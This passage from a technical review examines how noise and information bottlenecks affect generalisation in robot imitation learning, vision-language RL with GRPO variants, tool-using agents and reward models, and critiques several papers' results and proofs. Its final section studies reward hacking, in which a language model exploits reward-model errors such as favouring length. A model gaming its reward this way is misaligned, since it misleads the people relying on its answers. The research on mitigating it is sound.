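The researchers trained policies on two to five shapes, with 400 demonstrations of each, and tested them with 24 attempts per shape. The policies had memory, which they needed to imitate a search. Policies that imitated blindfolded operators did better on unseen shapes in every comparison, and their advantage was larger when they had trained on fewer shapes.

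A further experiment added random noise to the operators' video instead of covering the hole. These policies trained on the square and the star:

| Operators' view | Operators' success | Square, star (trained) | Plus, ellipse (unseen) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 100% | 71%, 67% | 20%, 17% |
| Noise of up to 100 per pixel value | 96% | 100%, 88% | 96%, 79% |
| Noise of up to 170 | 95% | 92%, 71% | 58%, 62% |
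| Noise of up to 200 | 58% | 46%, 38% | 21%, 54% |
| Hole covered | 100% | 96%, 96% | 100%, 96% |

Moderate noise worked almost as well as covering the hole, and nobody had to decide which part of the image to hide. The operators themselves often failed when the noise was strongest.

The main differences are too large to be due to chance, even with 24 attempts per shape. However, the researchers gave the peg demonstrations themselves, so they knew which result they hoped for. The policies that imitated sighted operators also failed about 30 per cent of the time on the shapes they had trained on, so part of the benefit is unrelated to new shapes. A search includes many misaligned pegs and corrections, which a direct insertion rarely does.

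### Blindfolded players in Maze and Heist

The same study tested the idea on the Procgen games Maze and Heist. Twenty volunteers played 200 levels of each game, once normally and once with everything hidden except a small area around their character. Policies trained on the two sets of demonstrations did about equally well on the training levels, but on unseen levels, the policy that imitated players with the restricted view did better in both games.

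Blindfolded players took longer routes, so the same number of demonstrations contained more data. To see whether this explained the advantage, the researchers collected extra demonstrations from sighted players on 100 Maze levels:

| Players | Demonstrations | Total steps | Score on unseen levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sighted | 2,000 | 57,166 | 3.35 |
| Sighted, extra data | 4,608 | 115,290 | 3.65 |
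| Blindfolded | 2,000 | 103,238 | 6.37 |

Doubling the sighted players' data barely helped. A sighted player takes the shortest route, which depends on the layout of the whole maze. A network has to either learn to plan such routes or memorise them to imitate that player. A blindfolded player follows simpler rules that work in any maze, such as turning back at a dead end. ExpGen's explorer generalised well in Maze for a similar reason.

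### A bound based on what the demonstrator knows

*Blindfolded Experts Generalize Better* also gives a theoretical argument. Let $T$ be the task, such as a particular maze, and let $Z$ be the demonstrator's internal state, meaning whatever the demonstrator has in mind when choosing an action. Without constants and smaller terms, the theorem limits the cloned policy's average shortfall from the best possible return to

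$$RH\left(\mathcal{E}_{\text{gen}} + \mathcal{E}_{\text{opt}} + \sqrt{\frac{k \ln(k/\delta)}{m}\; I(T;Z)} + \frac{1}{n}\ln\frac{Nm}{\delta}\right).$$

- $R$ is the highest possible return and $H$ is the maximum number of steps in an episode.
- $\mathcal{E}_{\text{gen}}$ is how often the demonstrator's action differs from the best one. If the only reward is for finishing, a slow search that succeeds can still count as optimal, and this term is zero.
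- $\mathcal{E}_{\text{opt}}$ is how often the cloned policy disagrees with the demonstrations it trained on.
- $I(T;Z)$ is the mutual information between the task and the demonstrator's internal state. A blindfold lowers it.
- $m$ is the number of training tasks and $n$ is the number of demonstrations of each.
- $k$ is the number of possible actions, $N$ is the number of policies the network could represent, and $\delta$ sets the confidence level.

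According to the theorem, halving the demonstrator's information about the task reduces the third term as much as doubling the number of training tasks. The proof assumes that the demonstrator always acts the same way after the same history, that the network can represent the demonstrator's policy, and that the numbers of actions and policies are finite. The researchers expect they can drop the assumptions about consistent behaviour and a finite number of policies, but continuous actions are harder. The theorem therefore doesn't cover the robot arm, whose movements are continuous.

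It is also too loose to explain the Maze results. With 500 steps, four moves, 100 levels, $\delta = 0.05$, 1 nat of information and an omitted constant of only 1, the third term alone allows a shortfall of about 209, although the largest possible return is 1.

A more serious problem is that the third term comes from the supervised bound of Kawaguchi and colleagues for a fixed encoder, which applies when the learner receives only the code $Z$, whereas here the learner receives the full images. Suppose a demonstrator knows nothing about the maze and always performs the same successful routine, so $I(T;Z) = 0$. A policy could fit all the demonstrations by performing that routine in the training mazes, but do something useless in every other maze. With enough demonstrations, the bound on its shortfall would still be close to zero.

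Networks probably don't learn such policies, because a single routine for all mazes is easier to fit. The benefit of a blindfold therefore seems to depend both on how networks learn and on how little the demonstrator knows.

### A bottleneck inside the policy

*Information Filtering via Variational Regularization for Robot Manipulation* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) puts the bottleneck in the policy instead. It modifies DP3, which produces actions by diffusion. DP3 starts with random numbers, and a network called the decoder repeatedly removes noise from them until a sequence of actions remains. The decoder has about 250 million parameters, but the scene description that guides it contains only 64 or 128 numbers.

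They suspected that such a large decoder adds irrelevant detail. In one design, skipping layer 8 of 12 after training raised the door-opening success rate from 55 to 70 per cent. Removing a block of features from another design helped on three tasks but hurt on a fourth, so whether those features are useful seems to depend on the task.

Their method places a VIB after the suspect layer. If $z$ is the layer's output and $c$ is the information that guides the decoder, the training loss is

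$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\|\hat a - a\|^2 + \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(p(\hat z \mid z, c)\,\|\,\mathcal{N}(0,I)\big)\Big],$$

where $a$ is the demonstrated sequence of actions, $\hat a$ is the decoder's prediction and $\hat z$ is the noisy code passed to the next layer. Average success rates rose on all three sets of simulated tasks:

| Tasks | U-Net decoder | Transformer decoder |
|---|---|---|
| RoboTwin 2.0 (two arms) | 56.6% → 63.8% | 62.7% → 67.0% |
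| Adroit (robot hand) | 68.6% → 73.7% | 70.4% → 73.8% |
| MetaWorld (one arm) | 63.1% → 68.1% | 64.6% → 67.7% |

Results on individual tasks varied. With the U-Net decoder, adding the bottleneck raised success at opening a microwave from 61 to 88 per cent but lowered success at placing one object to the right of another from 49 to 42 per cent. A real robot stacked cups in 13 of 15 attempts with the bottleneck, only two more than without it. The policies were tested on the same tasks they were trained on, so these experiments measure how well they learned those tasks, not whether they generalise to new ones.

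Compression probably did not cause most of the improvement. For most tasks with the U-Net decoder, Zhang and colleagues set $\beta$ to $10^{-9}$. At that weight, even a code carrying 8,000 nats adds only 0.000008 to the loss. The U-Net also has connections that carry features around the bottleneck, so the penalty doesn't limit the total information that reaches the actions.

A comparison on four tasks supports the same conclusion. The average success rate was 63.8 per cent for the original policy, 67.2 with dropout and 71.6 with the full method. When the bottleneck no longer received $c$, the average fell to 66.4, slightly below dropout. Much of the gain may therefore come from giving the bottleneck extra information about the scene. Zhang and colleagues also set $\beta$ separately for some tasks, an advantage the original policy didn't have.

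### Noisy observations and noisy actions

*Much Ado About Noising* (Pan, Anantharaman and colleagues, 2025) examines why policies based on diffusion and similar methods often outperform regression, which predicts an action in one step. It traces the advantage to combining noise with repeated refinement, and introduces a minimal policy that uses only those two features.

The minimal policy first predicts an action $a$ from the observation $o$. It then receives the same observation with a rough version of the action and predicts $a$ again. During training, the rough version is

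$$0.9\,a + 0.1\,z,$$

where $z$ is standard Gaussian noise. During testing, it is 0.9 times the policy's own first prediction, with no noise added. Training with noise teaches the second step to correct an imperfect first prediction.

On a task that requires hanging a tool precisely on a frame, the minimal policy succeeded 80 per cent of the time. A one-step policy with noise and a two-step policy without noise each succeeded 54 per cent of the time, no better than regression. Noise on actions therefore helped only when the policy had a second step in which to correct errors.

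Pan and colleagues then added noise to the observation in the first step as well, and kept the second step and its noisy action unchanged. They tested three network designs on the tool task and on a task in which two robot arms move an object. Success fell to zero on both tasks with two of the designs. With the third, the best result fell from 92 to 13 per cent on the tool task and from 79 to 61 per cent on the two-arm task. A variant that trained the second step on the policy's own first prediction, also with noisy observations, failed completely with every design.

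They attribute the failures to conflicting data. Suppose two gripper positions differ by 0.05 in one feature and require opposite actions, +1 and −1. After noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 is added, a reading that falls exactly on the first position has a 53 per cent chance of coming from it and a 47 per cent chance of coming from the second. A network that minimises squared error then learns to output about 0.06 for that reading instead of 1. Noise on the action causes no such conflict, because the clean observation still shows which action is right.

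Averaging alone may not explain success rates of exactly zero, and Pan and colleagues also report unstable training. They used one noise level, so weaker observation noise might do less harm.

### When the policy needs the hidden information

These studies restrict information at different points. A blindfold limits what the demonstrator sees, but the policy still receives the full image and can use anything in it. Zhang and colleagues restrict one layer of the policy, while other connections still carry information about the scene. Observation noise degrades the policy's input, so during training the policy loses details it needs to choose a precise action.

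Hiding part of the policy's input can still work if the rest contains what it needs. Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Do You Need Proprioceptive States in Visuomotor Policies?*, removed the readings of the robot's own position and joint angles. They trained a robot to put a pen in a holder on a table 80 cm high, then changed the table's height:

| Position readings | Success at 72 cm | Success at 90 cm |
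|---|---|---|
| Included | 0 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| Included, with random errors of up to 5 cm in height | 24 of 30 | 11 of 30 |
| Removed | 30 of 30 | 17 of 30 |
| Removed, with two wide-angle wrist cameras | 30 of 30 | 29 of 30 |

With accurate readings, the policy had learned to move to particular heights. Random errors made the readings less reliable, which encouraged the policy to use the camera images. The noise helped here because the images already showed where the pen and holder were.

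Across several tasks, removing the readings raised average success from 0 to 85 per cent at new heights and from 6 to 64 per cent when objects moved sideways. This worked only when the policy's actions were movements relative to the gripper's current position. With absolute positions or joint angles as actions, success at new heights was zero. Zhao and colleagues also found that removing an overhead camera helped in their hardest tests, because the wrist cameras showed everything necessary and the overhead view changed with the table.

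Removing a camera had the opposite effect in a study by Liu, Sima and colleagues (2026), in *PerturBot*. Their robot had to pick up a named object and put it in a named container, and it was easily distracted by objects near its wrist camera. The researchers tried several changes to its training:

| Change to training | Success in 50 test scenes |
|---|---|
| None | 42% |
| Generic noise and dropout | 44% |
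| Images of distracting objects, away from the gripper's path | 52% |
| Images of distracting objects, placed anywhere | 40% |
| Wrist camera removed | 26% |

With 50 scenes, the margin of error is about 14 percentage points, so the smaller differences are uncertain. Still, the comparison between the two kinds of distractors fits the idea of conflicting data. An object in the gripper's path can change the right action, but the recorded demonstration still moves straight through it. This conflict doesn't arise when the object is beside the path, because the right action stays the same.

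Separate tests of 50 trials each gave clearer results. Without a wrist camera, the robot reached for a distracting object in 12 per cent of trials, compared with 68 per cent for the original policy. But when Liu and colleagues asked for a different object, it chose the right one in only 48 per cent of trials, down from 88 per cent.

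## Language-model agents: noisy images, users and tools during training

Language models first learn from fixed text, much as the robot policies learned from recorded demonstrations. Many then train by reinforcement learning, in which the model produces its own answers and receives rewards for good ones. Noise at this stage can again change the data the model learns from.

Researchers have added noise to the images that models answer questions about, and to the users and software tools that models work with. Most of the gains seem to come from better exploration or from practice with similar noise. The best evidence of less overfitting comes from bottlenecks in reward models, the networks that score a language model's answers during training.

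### Learning from groups of answers

Most of this work builds on group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a relative of PPO that has no critic. For each question, the model samples several answers and a program gives each one a reward $r_i$. The advantage of an answer is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}.$$

If one of four answers is correct and earns 1 while the others earn 0, the correct answer has an advantage of about 1.73 and each of the others has about −0.58. The update then uses these advantages in PPO's clipped objective. If all four answers earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that question, so GRPO needs rewards that differ within each group.

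A model can overfit at this stage by relying on clear instructions and on tools that always return tidy results. It can also learn shortcuts that work only on the training questions. If the rewards come from a learned reward model, it can exploit that model's mistakes.

### Noisy images for sampling, clean images for learning

In *NoisyGRPO*, Qiu, Ning and colleagues (2025) trained vision-language models, which answer questions about images, on about 13,000 questions. They found that with ordinary GRPO, higher training rewards didn't reliably bring better results on other tests. They suspected that the sampled answers were too similar and that rewarding only the final answer encouraged shortcuts.

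The method samples four answers per question, each from a copy of the image with a different amount of Gaussian noise. It draws each noise level $n_i$ uniformly between 0 (a clean image) and 1 (almost pure noise). The update uses the clean image, so the model learns to give the better answers when the image has no noise.

Selective noise injection adds noise to the update to regularise the network, but not while the agent acts, because one bad move can end a game early. Noise does less harm when a language model is sampling answers to a question, because a poor answer spoils only one sample in a group, and the noise can supply the variety that GRPO needs.

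Sampling from noisy images has a drawback, however. The probability ratio in the update uses the clean image for both the old and the new policy, so it doesn't correct for sampling the answers from the noisy one. If an answer has a probability of 0.30 given the noisy image and 0.01 given the clean one, it appears 30 times as often as it would in ordinary training, but its ratio still starts at 1.

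Qiu and colleagues try to compensate by including the noise level in the advantage. They normalise the rewards within the group to get $\hat r_i^{\,s}$, and normalise $1 - n_i$ in the same way to get $\hat r_i^{\,n}$. With their settings, the combined score is

$$\hat r_i = (1-w)\,\hat r_i^{\,s} + w\,\hat r_i^{\,n}, \qquad w = \frac{0.1}{0.1 + \dfrac{0.01}{0.01 + v}},$$

where $v$ is the variance of the rewards in the group. Normalising $\hat r_i$ once more gives the advantage.

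This formula can give the noise level more weight than correctness. Suppose four answers have noise levels of 0.1, 0.3, 0.7 and 0.9, and only those at 0.3 and 0.7 are right. If right answers earn 1 and wrong ones earn 0, then $v = 0.25$ and $w \approx 0.72$. The wrong answer at 0.1 gets an advantage of 0.82, while the right answer at 0.7 gets −0.23. It makes sense to distrust a right answer based on a barely visible image, because it may be a guess, but it is harder to justify reinforcing a wrong answer.

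When all four rewards are equal, the formula still favours answers from cleaner images, whereas ordinary GRPO gives no training signal. Some of the method's benefit may therefore come from this extra signal. The average weight on the noise level fell during training.

The table shows results for models with 3 billion (3B) and 7 billion (7B) parameters:

| Test | Model size | Before training | GRPO | NoisyGRPO |
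|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMStar (general questions) | 3B | 55.4 | 54.5 | 58.2 |
| MMStar (general questions) | 7B | 63.2 | 62.6 | 65.8 |
| MME-RealWorld-Lite (real-world images) | 3B | 42.1 | 40.8 | 44.0 |
| MME-RealWorld-Lite (real-world images) | 7B | 43.6 | 42.3 | 44.6 |

GRPO made both models slightly worse on these tests than before training, which suggests overfitting, while NoisyGRPO improved them. These were standard tests without added noise, so practice with noisy images can't fully explain the improvement.

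Qiu and colleagues had no separate validation set and chose their settings using MMStar scores, so the MMStar gains are probably somewhat too high. One setting is the threshold for how closely an open-ended answer must match the reference answer to earn a reward. Changing it from 0.6 to 0.5 or 0.7 lowered the 3B model's score from 58.2 to about 56.5, which was still better than GRPO.

Adding noise to the sampled answers while keeping GRPO's usual advantage worsened performance on MMStar. The improvement therefore depended on the revised advantage, and the experiment doesn't show that image noise is a good regulariser by itself.

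### Better exploration in geometry problems

*NoisyRollout* (Liu, Ni and colleagues, 2025) uses a simpler method. For each of 2,100 geometry problems, a 7B model samples six answers from the clean image and six from a noisy copy. All twelve answers form one group, and the update again uses the clean image. The noise decreases as training proceeds.

They repeated the comparison with GRPO using four random seeds. Accuracy on new geometry problems was 2.2 to 2.9 percentage points higher with noise, and average accuracy on five other tests was 1.2 to 2.0 points higher. Accuracy on the training problems also ended higher with noise, so the improvement on new problems isn't evidence of less overfitting.

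Better exploration is a more likely explanation. The sampled answers were more varied early in training, and the noise seems to have produced a more useful kind of variety than other methods did. Liu and colleagues tried raising the sampling temperature, which makes the model's word choice more random, but the best average this gave over six tests was 56.7 per cent, compared with 58.5 per cent for NoisyRollout. Sampling 20 clean answers per problem also did worse than sampling six clean and six noisy ones.

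They also tried updating the model with the same noisy image that had produced the answer. This is closer to the input noise that Bishop analysed, but it gave no meaningful improvement over GRPO. They tested only a few settings, so a better-tuned version might work.

The results depended heavily on the strength of the noise, which Liu and colleagues measured in steps of a process that gradually turns an image into noise. Starting at 500 steps worked best. Starting at 550 steps reduced accuracy on new geometry problems from 54.9 to 39.6 per cent, about the same as before training, and at 600 steps training broke down. Keeping the noise constant instead of reducing it lowered accuracy to 43.9 per cent. Cropping and rotating the images, which had helped in some Procgen games, also made training unstable. The researchers attribute this to the loss of essential information, which left the model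 with no correct answers to learn from.

### Unreliable users and tools

*NoisyRollout* adds noise to help a model that will later receive clean images. *Learning to Act under Noise* instead prepares agents for conditions that are themselves noisy. The agents are Qwen3 language models with 8 or 32 billion parameters, which talk to simulated users and call software tools to complete tasks such as changing a booking. During training, another language model introduces two kinds of problem:

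- Users may be vague, change their minds or add irrelevant details.
- Tools may return errors, incomplete results, false information or unnecessary details.

The underlying task stays the same, so the agent should still be able to complete it. Unlike the image methods, this one also uses the noisy conversation in the update.

The agent makes 64 attempts at each task, at most half of them with noise. The program normalises the advantages separately for clean and noisy attempts:

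$$A_i^{\text{clean}} = \frac{r_i - \mu_{\text{clean}}}{\sigma_{\text{clean}}}, \qquad A_j^{\text{noise}} = \frac{r_j - \mu_{\text{noise}}}{\sigma_{\text{noise}}},$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in each group. Suppose the agent succeeds in three-quarters of clean attempts and one-quarter of noisy ones. In a single combined group, every success would have an advantage of 1. With separate groups, a clean success gets 0.58 and a noisy one 1.73, so the agent gets more credit for succeeding under harder conditions.

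Training starts without noise. Once the agent's success rate with a given kind of noise is within 5 percentage points of its success rate without noise, the program makes that noise harder and more frequent. This resembles Lu and colleagues' gradual tightening of a bottleneck, since in both cases the agent first learns the task under easier conditions.

The table compares the 8-billion-parameter agent with one trained with GSPO and no noise. GSPO is the GRPO variant that the method builds on. Scores are the percentage of attempts that succeeded.

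| Task | Noisy test: GSPO | Noisy test: trained with noise | Clean test: GSPO | Clean test: trained with noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retail | 31.8 | 36.4 | 46.5 | 47.6 |
| Airline | 32.5 | 38.0 | 37.5 | 40.0 |
| Telecom | 34.4 | 38.4 | 39.0 | 40.8 |
| Delivery | 16.0 | 21.5 | 21.3 | 22.3 |
| In-store services | 15.0 | 16.3 | 23.0 | 24.0 |
| Travel | 2.8 | 4.8 | 4.5 | 5.0 |

Training with noise raised the success rate by an average of 3.8 percentage points in the noisy tests and 1.3 points in the clean ones. The larger model improved by 4.7 points in the noisy tests and 1.8 points in the clean ones.

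The larger gain under noise probably comes from practice with similar noise in training. The noisy test was *AgentNoiseBench* (2026), which, like the training, uses unreliable users and tools. Eight of the benchmark's twelve authors also worked on *Learning to Act under Noise*, which didn't test the agents on a kind of noise that was absent from training.

Practice with noise doesn't so easily explain the gains in clean tests, which were small but appeared in all six tasks with both models. The researchers suggest that noise makes the training tasks harder and so encourages more general strategies. Another possible reason is that the agents trained with noise wrote about twice as much text, even in clean conversations. The paper gives no scores on the training tasks, so readers can't tell whether overfitting decreased.

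An experiment on the Delivery task shows how much the method depends on mixing clean and noisy attempts:

| Training | Noisy test | Clean test |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.75 | 13.75 |
| Without noise | 16.00 | 21.25 |
| Noise in every attempt | 13.25 | 14.75 |
| Mixed attempts, fixed difficulty | 20.00 | 21.50 |
| Full method | 21.50 | 22.25 |

An agent trained with noise in every attempt did worse than one trained without noise, even when the test was noisy. This resembles the indoor-training effect that Bono and colleagues found in small video games. In this experiment, mixing in clean attempts avoided most of the problem, and the schedule helped a little further. The experiment didn't test the separate normalisation on its own.

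### Bottlenecks on reasoning

Language models often write out their reasoning before giving an answer. Lei, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting LLM Reasoning via Information Bottleneck*, treat this reasoning, $r$, as a code between the question $q$ and the correct answer $a$. They aim to minimise

$$I(q;r) - \beta\, I(r;a).$$

Here $\beta$ multiplies the information about the answer, so a larger value loosens the bottleneck.

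Their program doesn't use a noisy code or a KL penalty. After several approximations, it adds the term

$$\sum_t A_t H_t$$

to the usual objective, where $A_t$ is the advantage of the token (piece of text) at position $t$ and $H_t$ is the entropy of the model's choice at that position. This rewards randomness where the advantage is positive and penalises it where the advantage is negative. In effect, it is a selective entropy bonus.

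On three sets of mathematics problems, the average score of a 7B model rose from 31.5 to 33.7 per cent with PPO, and from 40.6 to 42.7 per cent with DAPO, a variant of GRPO. An ordinary entropy bonus lowered both scores. The three sets contain only 100 problems in total, and the scores come from the checkpoints (saved versions of the model) that did best on those same problems.

Lei and colleagues write that overfitting is "rarely a concern" when language models train this way, and they set $\beta$ to favour accuracy over compression. The gains are therefore better evidence for selective exploration than for a bottleneck that reduces overfitting.

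They also derive a generalisation bound from the theorem of Kawaguchi and colleagues, but the proof wrongly assigns a finite value to the KL divergence between a single point and a Gaussian, which is infinite. If training barely changes the network, the resulting upper limit on mutual information can be negative, although mutual information itself cannot.

Other methods also use the term "bottleneck" loosely. *IIB-LPO* (2026) also approximates its bottleneck objective with entropy weighted by advantage. *Reasoning as Compression* (2026) uses a bottleneck to shorten a model's reasoning and save computation, not to prevent overfitting.

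### Bottlenecks in reward models

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, and a reward model learns to predict which one they prefer. The language model then trains to maximise the reward model's score. If longer answers won more often in the comparisons, the reward model may favour length itself, and the language model may learn to write needlessly long answers. The score then rises while the answers get worse, which is known as reward hacking or overoptimisation.

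Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *InfoRM*, put a VIB inside the reward model. The encoder turns each answer $x$ into a noisy code $z$, and a small network $g$ turns the code into a score. For a preferred answer $x_w$ and a rejected answer $x_l$, training maximises

$$\log \sigma\big(g(z_w) - g(z_l)\big) - \beta\Big[D_{\text{KL}}\big(p(z \mid x_w)\,\|\,\mathcal{N}(0,I)\big) + D_{\text{KL}}\big(p(z \mid x_l)\,\|\,\mathcal{N}(0,I)\big)\Big],$$

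where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which converts the difference in scores into a probability. A reward model learns from a fixed set of labelled examples, so the supervised theory of bottlenecks applies more directly to it than to a policy. But the language model's answers change during training, so the reward model soon has to judge answers unlike those it learned from.

To measure overoptimisation, Miao and colleagues used a large reward model in place of human judges. It labelled the training data for smaller reward models and later assessed the language models. When 25 per cent of the labels were deliberately wrong, training against an ordinary reward model eventually made the answers worse, even as that model's scores for them kept rising. With InfoRM, both the scores and the quality kept rising. InfoRM was also more robust when the language model trained on prompts from a different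 dataset.

Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, tested the reward models directly. The table gives their average accuracy on two familiar datasets, which supplied the training comparisons, and four unfamiliar ones:

| Base model | Familiar: ordinary | Familiar: InfoRM | Unfamiliar: ordinary | Unfamiliar: InfoRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 72.9% | 73.2% | 56.3% | 59.8% |
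| Llama3-8B | 71.8% | 73.2% | 58.4% | 60.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 73.7% | 73.5% | 60.0% | 61.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 74.2% | 73.8% | 64.1% | 65.4% |

With Mistral and Qwen2.5, accuracy fell slightly on familiar data and rose on unfamiliar data. A bottleneck that removed features useful only in the original datasets would have this effect. The evidence for less overfitting is stronger here than in the noise experiments, although the gains are modest. The comparison doesn't include dropout or a fixed amount of noise, so it can't show that compression itself caused the gains.

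The bottleneck didn't stop reward hacking completely. On prompts that test whether a model avoids harmful answers, quality still declined late in training. With Qwen2.5 models, InfoRM also did worse on these prompts than the common method of keeping an ordinary reward model and penalising the language model for moving too far from its original word probabilities. InfoRM won 29.7 per cent of the comparisons judged by GPT-4 and lost 37.8 per cent.

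Miao and colleagues also found that answers GPT-4 had identified as reward hacking usually had codes far from those of the original model's answers, so they added a penalty for this distance to the language model's training. With the penalty, InfoRM won 33.9 per cent of the same comparisons and lost 27.1 per cent. The extra gain came from limiting how far the answers could move rather than from compressing the codes further.

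*Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) proposes a narrower penalty than InfoRM's. It penalises only the mutual information between the reward model's prediction and a bias that the researchers have named in advance, so it can't remove biases they haven't noticed.
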